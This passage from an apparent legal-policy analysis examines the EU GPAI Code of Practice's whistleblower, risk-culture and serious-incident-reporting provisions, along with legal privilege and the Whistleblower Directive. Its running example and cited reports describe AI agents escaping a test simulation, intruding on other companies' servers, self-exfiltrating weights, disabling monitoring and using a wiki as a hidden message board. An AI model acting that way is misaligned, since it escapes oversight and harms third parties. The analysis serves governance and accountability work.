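The second draft had also suggested performance indicators for whistleblowing, such as records of AI-related reports by type of concern and of how quickly companies responded. Some participants read such suggestions as compulsory and thought the governance provisions too prescriptive. The third draft contained no performance indicators. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI model providers see more flexibility in EU code of practice*, described the third draft's whistleblower protection as "toned-down". That is fair for larger companies, which no longer faced a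 detailed set of expectations, but staff at very small companies gained a promise they had not had before.

The most important change came after March 2025, when the drafters moved the promise not to retaliate into the list of indicators. The final Code gives no reason for the move. In its assessment *GPAI Code of Practice*, ALLAI, a civil society group that took part in the drafting, welcomes the commitment to a strong internal risk culture but criticises the last months of the process. ALLAI objects that several closed-door workshops with providers replaced open feedback, and that the final text made limited use of views from outside industry. The European Commission had announced in March that the drafters also planned extra workshops for civil society and for companies that build on the models.

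None of this shows that providers asked for the move. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a detailed list of industry-side requests, called for making outside assessments optional and ending compulsory reporting of near misses, arguing that both went beyond the AI Act. It did not object to the provisions on retaliation or risk culture. The drafters may simply have put everything about staff under one heading to save space. They were under pressure to shorten the text, and the safety chapter went from 16 commitments to 10.

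Whatever the reason, the wording changed along with the position:

- "Any worker" became "any person", and the final text added "publishing" and the examples of retaliation. These changes widened the protection.
- The condition about reasonable grounds is new. The third draft protected workers who gave information to the authorities without any test of what they believed.
- Workers no longer get a yearly reminder of an AI Office mailbox. The company tells them about its own policy instead, which may or may not mention the AI Office.
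- The third draft gave rewards for cautious behaviour and for flagging risks internally as an example of good incentives. The final text mentions incentives in general terms and adds independence for risk staff.
- Under the third draft, a company could satisfy the promise on culture by following certain general standards for risk management. The final measure has no such shortcut.

Unfortunately, the example about rewards was dropped. An engineer deciding whether to write down an awkward observation can easily imagine the downsides, and a company that visibly rewards such notes gives the engineer a reason to write it down.

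### Does the AI Act support a promise about staff?

Article 55 does not mention staff, so critics can argue that a code meant to help providers meet their existing duties should not create new ones. *How to Finalise the GPAI Code*, published by the Disruptive Competition Project, a technology policy group in Washington, made this argument in general terms in response to the third draft. It called for the Code to be "fully aligned" with the Act and warned that overreach would put signatories at a disadvantage. Critics can add that the EU already has a whistleblower law, which Article 87 applies to the Act, and that two overlapping sets of rules help nobody if their details differ.

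The reply is that a company cannot assess risks that its staff are afraid to mention, and the people running the tests are usually the first to notice problems. The third draft cited the duties to assess systemic risk and to track serious incidents as the legal basis for its promise. The argument is stronger for small firms, because a company with 40 employees can build a very capable model if it has enough computing power, but the directive generally requires internal reporting channels only at companies with at least 50 employees.

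The critics have a good point about the second draft, which tried to summarise another law. Their argument is much weaker against a one-sentence promise not to punish people who inform the regulator. It also does not explain the final text. Article 55 mentions neither risk culture nor retaliation, yet the Code makes the vague promise about culture binding and turns the precise one about retaliation into an example. If the legal basis were the problem, the Code should have treated both promises the same way.

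The precise promise would have been more useful to workers. A regulator can establish whether a company demoted someone after they wrote to the AI Office, although proving the motive may be hard. It would be harder to judge whether the company promoted a healthy culture in the same year, because almost any answer is defensible.

### What the AI Office gets to see

The AI Office receives each signatory's Framework without asking for it. The Framework has to outline how responsibilities are divided and the processes by which the company follows the safety chapter. For risk culture, a short paragraph could be enough. The Code does not specifically require the Framework to include survey results, the number of internal reports or a list of complaints about retaliation.

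Under Measure 10.1, signatories keep detailed descriptions of their models, evaluations and safety mitigations, which the AI Office can request. They also keep track of the processes, measures and key decisions in their risk management, and of their reasons for relying on a particular practice to follow the Code. They need not store this second set of records in one place and may compile it when the AI Office asks. The second set seems to include the fact that a company surveys its staff, but probably not the answers, because a survey result is neither a process nor a decision.

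A signatory that surveys its staff has no clear duty to show the results to anyone, including the board and the staff themselves. Measure 10.2 requires signatories to publish only summaries of the Framework and of the reports on individual models, and only where publication is necessary to deal with systemic risk. The AI Office can formally request an existing survey, but Measure 8.3 does not oblige a company to conduct one.

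A signatory could make its risk culture easier for the AI Office to assess by writing specific practices into its Framework. If the company commits there to survey staff every year, missing a survey is a departure that it must record when it reviews the Framework, normally at least once a year. A commitment only to "a culture of openness" is much harder to depart from.

### A survey result that looks healthy

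Suppose the researcher's company has 1,000 employees, and 900 of them answer an anonymous survey. Of these, 828 (92%) agree that they feel comfortable raising concerns about systemic risk. The company includes the percentage in a presentation to the AI Office.

The team that tests agents has 30 members. Of the 24 who answered, only six (25%) agreed. Without this team, the company-wide figure would have been 94%, so widespread fear in the team most likely to see an agent escape lowered the headline result by about two percentage points.

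Most of the 828 work in sales, recruitment, finance and product design. They may be sincere, but few have ever had a concern about systemic risk to raise, so they are guessing how raising one would feel. If the company withholds results for groups of fewer than 50 people to protect their anonymity, the board will never see the 25% figure. The survey also misses anyone who resigned after managers ignored their warnings.

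Asking staff whether they are comfortable raising concerns can also mislead, because an engineer may be comfortable raising a concern by telephone but very reluctant to put it in writing. The survey would count this person as a success, although the company is losing the written record on which everyone else depends. It would be more useful to ask whether, in the past year, people had softened or left out a safety concern because of how a lawyer or regulator might read it. The answers should be reported separately for the teams that run dangerous tests, with small teams combined where necessary.

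If the AI Office demanded the results of every survey, some companies would ask gentler questions and others would stop asking, because their lawyers would not want a record showing, for example, that three quarters of the testers are afraid to speak. The AI Office could reduce this problem by recommending a few standard questions and having an independent firm put them to staff at every signatory. Companies could then no longer gain by choosing easy questions, although those that refused to take part would break no explicit rule.

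Figures on the use of internal channels are just as ambiguous. A low number of reports might mean that little went wrong or that staff don't trust the channel, while a high number might reflect trust or just trivial complaints. The AI Office would learn more by choosing, for example, ten failures from a company's test logs and asking who reported each one, how soon, in what words, and what the company did next. If the logs show ten escapes from a simulation and the channel contains only one report, a survey score of 92% is no reason to think the company's risk culture is healthy.

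Officials cannot learn from logs about a worry that nobody wrote down, so they would also have to talk to staff. The third draft had signatories offer the AI Office clarifications through documents or interviews, but Measure 10.1 in the final text provides only for documents. The AI Office can still ask to speak to a testing team without its managers present, and a signatory with a healthy risk culture should have little difficulty agreeing.

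## The duty to track and report serious incidents

Commitment 9 of the European Commission's Code is much more specific than the promises about staff. Signatories commit to tracking, documenting and reporting serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", with resources that match the severity of the incident. The commitment's four measures cover how companies find incidents (9.1), what they report (9.2), when they must report it (9.3) and how long they keep the documents (9.4).

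The AI Act sets no number of days for reporting serious incidents, so a signatory that misses one of the Code's deadlines has not automatically broken the law. But it will struggle to justify taking longer than it agreed to. Companies that did not sign the Code have no fixed deadline, though the AI Office may well judge them by the Code's deadlines.

### How companies find incidents

Under Measure 9.1, signatories "will consider" the Code's suggested methods for monitoring a model after its release. They also promise to review outside sources such as police reports, the press, social media, research papers and incident databases. They help users, companies that build on the model and other third parties report incidents by telling them about any direct channels to the signatory or the authorities.

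Companies that build on a model will often notice a failure before its developer does, but few of them yet have a legal duty to report it. *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line* (Hennis, 2026) explains that businesses using high-risk AI systems must tell the system's provider about a serious incident, but for the Act's main list of such systems, this duty starts only on 2 December 2027. In the meantime, companies can report directly to the AI Office, which has launched a complaint tool and a reporting channel for downstream providers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. This gives developers a reason to report promptly, since the AI Office may already know about the incident.

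Measure 9.1 does not mention the company's own staff. The researcher who read the log of the agent's intrusion is not a third party, and the measure does not connect incident tracking to the internal reporting channels in Measure 8.3. The suggested monitoring methods start at release, but the agent escaped during a test. A signatory could comply with the wording of Measure 9.1 and still have no procedure for moving a note from a test log into the incident file. The general commitment to "appropriate processes" should cover this, and the AI Office could fairly object to a process that leaves out test logs.

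### What goes into a report

Measure 9.2 lists nine items that signatories track, document and report, to the best of their knowledge:

1. when the incident began and ended, at least approximately;
2. the harm, and who suffered it;
3. the chain of events that led to it;
4. the model involved;
5. a description of the available material on the model's involvement;
6. what the company has done or intends to do in response;
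7. what it recommends that the authorities do;
8. a root cause analysis, covering the model's outputs, the inputs and other factors behind them, and any safeguards that failed;
9. any connected patterns from monitoring, such as data on near misses.

The first report needs only items 1 to 7. In the running example, the company could take the dates, the model and the chain of events from the log within a day. It would have to ask the server's owner to describe the harm, but signatories may record that information is missing. The Code therefore does not support a lawyer who wants to delay the first report until the investigation is complete.

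Item 5 covers only a description of the evidence, which makes it weaker than it looks. The company could describe the researcher's alarmed first note as "internal records of the test", and the AI Office would have to request the note to read it.

The Commission published a template for serious incident reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. Providers submit reports through EU SEND, a secure platform described on the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page.

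### The deadlines

The deadline for the first report depends on what the model's involvement led to.

| Kind of harm | First report due within | Named in Article 3(49)? |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Yes |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the removal of model weights from secure storage by an intruder or the model itself | 5 days | No |
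| Death of a person | 10 days | Yes |
| Serious harm to physical or mental health, property or the environment, or infringement of laws that protect fundamental rights | 15 days | Yes |

The reporting deadlines are presumably in calendar days, since the Code uses "business days" for some other deadlines. Signatories may miss the reporting deadlines "in exceptional circumstances", which the Code does not define.

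After the first report, the company sends the AI Office an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. An incident counts as resolved once the company has taken measures to repair the harm, if possible, and to assess and mitigate the related systemic risks. The company makes this judgement itself. Because only the final report must contain the root cause analysis, a company can postpone the analysis as long as it treats the incident as unresolved and keeps sending updates.

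### When the company "becomes aware"

The deadlines run from the day the signatory becomes aware of its model's involvement in the incident. Suppose the agent leaves its simulation on Monday 1 June and the company eventually treats the event as a serious cybersecurity breach. The five days could start at any of at least three points.

| Possible moment of awareness | Date | First report due |
|---|---|---|
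| The researcher reads the log and sees that the agent entered another company's server | Wednesday 3 June | Monday 8 June |
| The head of research hears about it from the testing team's manager | Monday 8 June | Saturday 13 June |
| The legal department concludes that the breach was serious | Friday 19 June | Wednesday 24 June |

The earliest date fits the text best. The reporting deadline depends on when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, and the researcher knew about that from the first reading. The company doesn't need proof that its model caused the harm. It only has to "suspect with reasonable likelihood" that it did. However, Measure 9.3 does not specify whose knowledge counts as the company's. If only executives count, a manager who is slow to tell them can delay the deadline by a week without anyone breaking a rule. That interpretation would be hard to reconcile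 with the recital that requires signatories to interpret the Code in light of its safety purpose.

A lawyer arguing for 19 June could point to the Commission's draft form for the related duty on high-risk AI systems. The *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025) has separate fields for the date of detection and the date when the manufacturer became aware that the incident was reportable. The form does not apply to general-purpose models, but their providers should record both dates too. In the example, the AI Office would then see the 16-day gap and could ask what happened during it.

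The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), which accompanies that form, advises providers to submit an initial report if they cannot tell within two days whether a disruption is irreversible.

The victim of an incident sometimes discloses it before the developer does. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes how the AI platform Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion in July 2026, five days before OpenAI revealed that its own agents were responsible. When an outsider reports an attack like this, the time limit for the developer's report starts only once the developer connects the attack with its model. A developer that checks its logs daily will usually make that connection sooner than one that checks them monthly, and so face an earlier deadline.

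### Cybersecurity breaches, which Article 3(49) does not name

The five-day category matters because the Commission reads the four harms in Article 3(49) narrowly. Under its draft guidance for high-risk systems, an infringement of fundamental rights is reportable only if it is significant and large-scale, and damage to property is serious if the owner can no longer use it for its intended purpose. The guidance excludes model providers but interprets the same definition, and the law firm Latham & Watkins recommends that companies subject to both duties align their reporting where possible. If an agent copied some files from one company's server, the incident would probably fall outside all four harms.

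The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), published eight days after the Code, support the extra category. The AI Office considers that the duty in Article 55 also covers "serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model or its physical infrastructure", including cyberattacks and the theft or self-exfiltration of a model's parameters, because such breaches may affect the provider's duties to mitigate systemic risk and protect the model.

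It is unclear whether a model's attack on someone else's server is a breach "related to the model". The duty to protect the model suggests that the phrase means attacks on the model, but the duty to mitigate systemic risk, which includes cyber offence, suggests that it also covers attacks by the model. The Code is clearer because its five-day deadline covers any serious breach that the model's involvement led to. Neither text explains what makes a breach serious, and Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes that the Act is also not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be.

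In the running example, an agent that looked around the server and left caused at most a near miss under Article 3(49) alone. But under the Code, entering the server without permission is arguably a breach in itself, which leaves only whether the breach was serious to be decided.

A company that wants to avoid reporting could still argue that "serious incident" means only the four harms, so a breach that causes none of them does not qualify, whatever Measure 9.3 contains. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and under the Code's glossary, the AI Act's definitions prevail over any competing interpretation. But Article 3(49) defines incidents involving AI systems, while Article 55 concerns models, so somebody has to adapt the definition. Under the Code's recital on interpretation, signatories are also to read the Code together with the AI Office's guidance.

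The AI Office's reading is more sensible. Without it, the developer of a very dangerous model would not have to report the theft of the model's weights until somebody used them to cause harm. But a court might hesitate to uphold a fine for failing to report something the legislators left out of the definition.

The guidelines also affect unreleased models. The Commission considers that a model's lifecycle begins at the start of its large pre-training run and that it remains the same model after release. This weakens the argument that the research exclusion covers incidents during testing, though Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers still contest the Act's reach. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) consider the Hugging Face incident reportable but warn that future incidents may not be. One difficulty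 is that a developer that abandons a model without ever selling it in Europe may never have become its "provider". Five days after a test, it may be unclear whether the company will release the model.

### Near misses

Signatories must report serious incidents to the AI Office, but they do not have to send a separate report on anything less serious. Near misses can still be grounds for reassessing the Framework (Measure 1.3) or updating a model report (Measure 7.6), and signatories take them into account when listing the risks that a model could pose (Measure 2.1). A serious incident report should also include data on any near misses connected to the incident (Measure 9.2).

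The AI Office can learn of a near miss from an updated model report, which it receives within five business days of the company approving it. But a near miss requires an update only if the company has reasonable grounds to believe that the event has "materially undermined" its case for the model's safety. Signatories also update the reports on their most capable released models at least every six months, with some exceptions, but the Code does not list near misses among the contents of these reports. The AI Office may therefore learn of a near miss only after a related serious incident.

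The Code is also vague about what records companies should keep. Measure 2.1 refers to information about near misses "pursuant to Commitment 9", but the tracking duty in Commitment 9 names only serious incidents. Companies can hardly use near misses to reassess risks if they did not record them, yet no measure specifies what a near-miss record should contain.

Often only luck determines whether an event is a serious incident or a near miss. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) mentions a general-purpose system that accidentally deleted all of a company's code. The Commission's draft guidance lists permanence among the factors that make damage serious. The same deletion could therefore be a serious incident for a business without backups and a near miss for one with them, even though the developer could learn the same lesson from both.

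A threshold is still necessary, because the AI Office would otherwise receive reports of every anomaly in testing. The Commission similarly defends its narrow reading of the definition as a way to filter out reports that require no action. Hennis applies the four harms to an episode in which OpenAI's agents used a dormant German wiki as a message board, and concludes that the law would not have required OpenAI to disclose it. Fischer and Presta (2026) observe in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies now decide how, when and what to report after their AI breaks out.

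This discretion matters a lot to a company because, if it classifies the agent's intrusion as a near miss, it faces no five-day deadline and doesn't have to give the AI Office a root cause analysis. The researcher's note may be the main obstacle to that classification, particularly if it describes how close the agent came to doing real damage.

### How the provisions affect what people write down

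The tracking duty is the strongest protection in Commitment 9 against legal filtering. Article 55 requires developers to track and document serious incidents as well as report them, so saying nothing can be a breach. If the owner of the server found traces of the agent and complained to the AI Office, a developer with no record would have to explain why it missed the intrusion or why nobody wrote it down.

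However, this duty falls on the company rather than its employees. A researcher who phones a colleague about an incident instead of opening a ticket does not break the AI Act, and may care more about their next performance review than about the company's incident records.

Because the reporting deadline runs from when a company becomes aware of an incident, the company has a reason to delay finding out. If the researcher's note starts the five days, a manager under pressure may tell testers to finish their analysis before they put anything in writing. Measure 9.3 reduces this problem by allowing a short, incomplete first report, which takes much less work than an investigation. The AI Office could reduce it further by being lenient when early impressions in these reports turn out to be wrong. The Commission's guidelines provide some basis for this, since they allow the Commission to treat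 commitments that a company has carried out under a code as a mitigating factor when setting a fine.

The root cause analysis is the most useful item for preventing another incident, but it also creates the most legal risk for the company because it contains the company's own account of which safeguards failed and why. Suppose the agent escaped through a badly configured network setting, and the testing team had earlier asked for two weeks to check the simulation but received two days. A report that gives only the network setting as the root cause would be accurate. Mentioning the two days would help other developers more, but it would also help the Commission prove negligence, so the company's lawyers may prefer to leave it out. The AI Office could counter this by asking in every case whether staff had raised the problem beforehand.

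Under Measure 9.4, signatories keep documentation of all relevant information gathered under Commitment 9 for at least five years from the date of the document or the incident, whichever is later. This prevents a company from deleting its incident records before then. It also keeps an engineer's hasty guess on file, which may discourage some engineers from guessing. The rule covers only information gathered under this commitment, so if nobody treats a chat message as information about an incident, the company's ordinary settings may delete it after a month.

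Evidence can also disappear during repairs. Article 73 of the Act, which covers high-risk systems, requires providers to tell the authorities before investigating in a way that alters the system and could affect later evaluation of the causes. The Commission's draft guidance includes changes to log files among the alterations to consider. Commitment 9 has no equivalent requirement. The testing team should be able to close the hole in the simulation the same afternoon, but it could copy the logs first.

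### Who has to respect "not an admission of wrongdoing"

Recital (j) of the Code states that a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing". This only records what the signatories recognise, and they had little reason to dispute it.

The Commission found the Code adequate, so a company could reasonably complain if officials treated a report alone as an admission of wrongdoing. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a law firm's commentary on the reporting template, also attributes to the Commission the principle that a report is not an admission. It compares this principle with EU data protection law, under which notifying the authorities of a data breach does not automatically lead to sanctions, but adds that it "remains to be seen" whether the principle will hold in practice.

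Courts have even less reason to follow the recital. If the owner of the server sues the developer, a national judge will decide what the report proves under national rules of evidence. The Commission's guidelines expressly do not extend to other EU laws, including those on liability. The claimant can also argue negligence without an admission, because the report already identifies the model, the chain of events and, in its final version, the safeguards that failed.

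Recital (j) therefore gives companies some reassurance about how the AI Office will react to a report, but very little about being sued. It refers only to the act of reporting, so it does not cover the researcher's internal notes. Only legislation could keep reports out of court, but without them a business that an AI agent has harmed might be unable to prove what happened.

### What confidentiality protects

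Article 78 of the AI Act gives companies firmer protection because it binds the authorities. Under the Commission's guidelines, it protects intellectual property, confidential business information, trade secrets, and public safety and security. Recital (d) of the Code confirms that information sent to the AI Office under the safety chapter falls under Article 78. A developer can therefore explain exactly how its agent escaped without expecting the details to reach competitors or criminals.

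Confidentiality protects a report from disclosure, but it does not stop the Commission from using the report in its own case against the company that sent it. It also does not cover the company's own copy, which a claimant can ask a court to order the company to produce. It is doubtful whether an engineer's opinion that managers rushed a test is a trade secret. Companies therefore have less excuse to file a thin report for fear of leaking dangerous details, but confidentiality does much less to reduce their fear of fines and lawsuits.

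### Whether lawyers can keep an incident file private

Legal privilege allows a client to withhold confidential communications with a lawyer. The leading EU judgment suggests that a company could not use it to withhold the researcher's warning and the root cause analysis from the Commission, even if its legal department ran the investigation to make them part of a request for legal advice.

In February 2003 the Commission ordered the chemicals company Akzo Nobel and its subsidiary Akcros to submit to an investigation into possible anti-competitive practices. Officials then examined documents at the companies' premises in the United Kingdom, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Judgment in Case C-550/07 P Akzo Nobel Chemicals Ltd v Commission* (2010). The companies claimed privilege for correspondence with Akzo's in-house lawyer. A lower court rejected the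 claim in 2007, and the Court of Justice dismissed the companies' appeal in 2010.

The Court declined to reconsider a rule it laid down in 1982, as the New York law firm Cahill explains in *Akzo Nobel Chemicals Ltd. v. Commission* (2010). WilmerHale's *No legal privilege in EU competition law investigations for in-house lawyers* summarises the rule's two conditions. The communication must serve the client's rights of defence, and the lawyer must be independent, meaning not an employee of the client. Advocate General Juliane Kokott, who advised the Court, took the view that Bar membership makes no difference, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General’s Opinion in Case C-550/07 P* (2010).

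The independence condition excludes a developer's in-house lawyers, including its general counsel. An outside firm would meet that condition, but a root cause analysis may still not be protected, because it mainly serves to prevent the next incident and Measure 9.2 requires one whether or not the company needs a defence. The 1982 judgment also limited the protection to lawyers entitled to practise in a member state, so a Californian developer could not simply rely on its usual San Francisco firm.

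Lawyers disagree about how broadly Akzo Nobel applies. Jones Day's *European Court of Justice Upholds Judgment* (2010) says it covers EU investigations and proceedings in general, including antitrust. vLex's *No Privilege to be an In-House Lawyer in the European Union* refers only to "certain investigations" by EU bodies. It adds that the common law position in member states is unaffected, so a national authority that receives an incident report might have to apply different rules from the AI Office.

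The ruling would probably carry over to AI Act proceedings, because the Commission is again the investigator and can again demand documents and impose fines. The Court excluded in-house lawyers because they depend on their employer, and that reason applies equally well to an AI developer. Kokott also pointed out that money-laundering rules exclude in-house lawyers from the privileges of the legal profession, according to a case summary, *Akzo Nobel Chemicals and Akcros Chemicals v Commission and Others*. The best counterargument is that the Court confined its ruling to competition law. A developer could add that in-house lawyers need frank information from engineers to recognise a reportable incident within five days. That is a good argument for changing the rule, but the Court refused to change it in 2010.

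The ruling might nevertheless be less useful to the AI Office than to competition officials, who can search a company's offices in a cartel investigation and see which documents exist. The Commission's guidelines list powers to request information from model providers, evaluate their models, require measures and impose fines. When the AI Office requests documents, the company's lawyers do the first search. The company risks a fine if it leaves something out, but the AI Office has to suspect that a memo exists before it can argue about privilege.

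American law gives companies broader legal privilege. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court held that privilege can cover what employees tell their company's lawyers, including in-house lawyers, so that the company can get legal advice. The privilege protects the communication but not the underlying facts. A claimant in California could still question the researcher about what the agent did, but might never see the memo in which the researcher explained it to the general counsel, even though the AI Office could probably demand that memo.

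This difference gives American developers another reason to send Brussels less detailed reports. Most US courts hold that a company that voluntarily gives a privileged document to a regulator can no longer withhold it from other opponents. It is debatable whether a legally required report is voluntary, so a careful lawyer may prefer to leave privileged material out of it.

Privilege is not reliable in the United States either. After a data breach in 2019, the bank Capital One had a law firm commission a report on the causes. In 2020, a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank to give the report to claimants, because the bank would have needed a similar one even without the prospect of litigation. Claimants could make the same argument about a signatory's root cause analysis, since the signatory has promised the AI Office to produce one.

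A developer could avoid much of this trouble by keeping two files. Engineers would record the facts, the causes and their doubts in an ordinary incident file that everyone running similar tests can read. Lawyers would keep a separate file for their advice on whether the company must report and whether anyone could sue. The company could still claim privilege for the advice where the law allows it, and the researcher's warning would reach the people who need it. Many lawyers would resist this, because a claimant could use the engineers' file in court.

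## Whistleblower law behind the Code

The Code's promise not to retaliate is one item in a list of examples, and a researcher who loses their job needs protection that a court will enforce. The main European law is *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (European Union, 2019), or the Whistleblower Directive. It sets minimum protections that each member state had to write into national law by December 2021. California has had a narrower statute for AI developers since January 2026.

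### Who can report, and to whom

The Directive covers people who learn through their work that someone has broken EU law, including employees, self-employed contractors, shareholders, board members, trainees and people who work for suppliers. It also covers former staff and job applicants who discover a breach during recruitment. It protects a whistleblower's colleagues and relatives if they could suffer at work because of the report.

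Whistleblowers must have reasonable grounds to believe that their information is true and falls within the Directive's scope. A reasonable suspicion is enough without proof, and it can concern a breach that is very likely to happen or an attempt to conceal one. A researcher who suspects that the company is hiding a reportable incident therefore does not have to wait for the reporting deadline to pass.

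Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal channel. An impartial person or department must follow up each report, and the reporter must receive an acknowledgement within seven days and feedback within three months of the acknowledgement. The company must keep the reporter's identity confidential and keep a record of every report. If it takes minutes of a phone call or meeting, it must let the reporter correct and sign them. This helps protect against legal filtering, because the file then contains a version that the reporter has approved. However, the Directive does not prevent a company from making its legal department the "impartial" recipient.

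It is also unclear whether the Directive protects informal warnings. It defines internal reporting broadly, as any oral or written communication of a breach within the organisation, but protects only internal reports made "in accordance with Article 7", which refers to the formal channels. If the researcher only told the head of the testing team about the agent's intrusion, the company could argue that this was not legally a report. A researcher who expects trouble would be safer sending the same warning through the formal channel.

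Workers may also go straight to the authorities. Member states must encourage them to try the internal channel first if it is likely to work and they do not fear retaliation, but workers do not have to do so to be protected. Staff at a company with 40 employees may have no internal channel, but they can still report externally, and the ban on retaliation applies to employers of every size.

### When a worker may go public

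The Directive is more definite than the Code about going public. It protects public disclosure in three situations:

- the worker has reported to the authorities, with or without an internal report first, and nobody has taken appropriate action in time, which normally means within three months and in justified cases six;
- the worker reasonably believes that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, for example because it could cause irreversible damage;
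- the worker reasonably believes that reporting to the authorities would risk retaliation or achieve little, for example because someone may destroy the evidence.

If the company has closed the hole in its simulation and the agent took nothing, the researcher would struggle to show an imminent danger and would normally have to report to the authorities and wait. The case for going public is much stronger if the company keeps running the same test with the hole still open. National laws on press freedom may separately protect people who speak to journalists.

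### Retaliation and the burden of proof

The Directive forbids retaliation such as dismissal, withheld promotion, negative performance reviews, blacklisting across an industry and psychiatric referrals, as well as threats and attempts to retaliate. Member states must also penalise companies that hinder reporting. That requirement could help a researcher whose employer finds a draft email to the AI Office and fires them before they send it, a case the Code's wording does not cover.

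The reversed burden of proof is probably the most valuable provision for workers. An employee would normally struggle to prove why a manager wrote a poor performance review, such as the one the researcher received after raising the alarm. Under the Directive, the researcher only has to establish that they made a protected report and suffered a detriment. The court then presumes retaliation, and the company must prove that it had duly justified grounds for the review. It may succeed, particularly if it recorded similar criticisms before the report.

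Confidentiality agreements do not prevent a protected report if the worker reasonably believed the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. Workers cannot sign these rights away. Departing AI staff have faced restrictive contracts. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI in 2024, risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. OpenAI backed down after media coverage. The Directive would override such an agreement only where it blocked a protected report, so it would not free a former employee to criticise the company in general.

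Workers are not liable for obtaining the information they report unless obtaining it was itself a crime. The researcher may therefore copy a log they were entitled to read, but may not hack into someone's mailbox to get it. The Directive also leaves national rules on legal privilege intact, so attaching a lawyer's memo about the incident could expose the researcher to a claim that attaching the original log would not.

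### How Article 87 brings in the AI Act

The Directive covers reports on a list of subjects, such as product safety, data protection and network security. Article 87 of the AI Act extends it to reports of any infringement of that Act. The July 2026 amendments to the Act left Article 87's single sentence unchanged, as Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy shows. The amendments took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), and their most consequential change was postponing the rules on high-risk systems.

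Article 87 has applied since 2 August 2026, a year after model providers' duties began. Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* quotes a Commission notice from the intervening period, which warned potential whistleblowers that they had "no legal protection against retaliation" if they breached a confidentiality agreement by reporting an infringement of the AI Act. If the agent in the running example escaped in June 2026 and the researcher wrote to the AI Office that month, they could have relied on the Directive only if the escape also involved a subject the Directive already covered, such as data protection. A report about the same escape sent after 2 August should qualify, because the Directive covers breaches that have already happened.

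Signatories recognise in Recital (d) of the Code that Measure 8.3, on risk culture, does not affect their obligations under the Directive, national whistleblower laws and Article 87. A company therefore cannot defend dismissing a whistleblower by arguing that the Code lists non-retaliation only as an example.

National law can still complicate a worker's protection, because a directive normally binds private employers only through the national laws that implement it. If a member state's whistleblower law covers a closed list of statutes that omits the AI Act, an employer could argue that the worker has no protection. The worker has a good answer, which is that Article 87 of the AI Act applies directly because it is part of a regulation. But the worker might have to argue this in court after losing their salary.

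The Directive also lets each member state decide whether companies and authorities must accept anonymous reports, how heavily to penalise retaliation and whether to protect more than the minimum. French law, for example, also covers threats to the general interest, and Irish law covers dangers to anyone's health or safety. A safety engineer in France or Ireland may therefore be protected for a warning that another member state's law would not cover.

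### The AI Office's own channel

The AI Office opened a whistleblower channel at the end of November 2025. Employees, contractors, shareholders and board members connected to model providers can use it (Pingen, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, 2026). They can write in any official EU language and attach documents in any relevant format (Law Society of Ireland, *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act*, 2025).

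The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* page describes a secure inbox where whistleblowers can follow the progress of their report and answer questions anonymously. This makes an anonymous tip much more useful, because officials can ask which log to request from the company. People with no professional connection to a provider have to use a separate complaints form, which requires a name and contact details, according to the Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool* page.

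The Commission's page on the channel gives no figures on use. The Directive provides for yearly statistics from member states on reports to national authorities, but not on reports to the AI Office. Even an annual count of reports, with the share that led to a request for information, would help staff judge whether using the channel is worth the risk.

A worker who reports to an EU body is protected on the same conditions as one who reports to a national authority. The AI Office's own duties to the worker are less clear, because the Directive's rules on confidentiality, acknowledgement and feedback are addressed to member states, not to the Commission. The AI Office has promised a high standard of confidentiality, but its page on the reporting channel sets no deadline for a reply. The natural waiting period before a worker may go public is three months, though a cautious worker would want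 the AI Office to confirm this.

A worker could report to a national regulator instead. But only the Commission enforces the rules on general-purpose models, so the regulator would have to pass the report on to it.

### Dangerous behaviour that breaks no law

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal. The Directive shares this limitation, although its definition of a breach also covers lawful acts that defeat the purpose of the rules.

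Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, so a researcher can often report a dangerous behaviour as a breach by describing what the company failed to do about it. A report that a new model tries to disable its monitoring does not by itself describe an infringement, but it very likely does if it adds that managers have refused to assess why. If the company has assessed the behaviour, documented its reasoning and decided to accept the risk, a researcher who thinks that decision reckless has a professional disagreement, but not necessarily a breach to report.

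A researcher who reported the agent's intrusion would have an easier case. Lawyers disagree about whether a cybersecurity breach is a serious incident under the Act, but the Commission's guidelines treat it as one. Relying on those guidelines would give the researcher reasonable grounds for the report, even if a court later adopted a narrower reading. The researcher's case is weaker if the model was unreleased, because the Act may not apply to it.

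Breaking the Code does not in itself infringe the Act. If a company commits to a test in its Framework and managers skip it, a researcher who reports this must link the omission to Article 55 to be sure of the Directive's protection.

### Staff in London and San Francisco

Many of the people who test the most advanced models work outside the EU. They can use the AI Office's channel, but the Directive takes effect through member states' national laws, which will rarely govern an employment contract in California.

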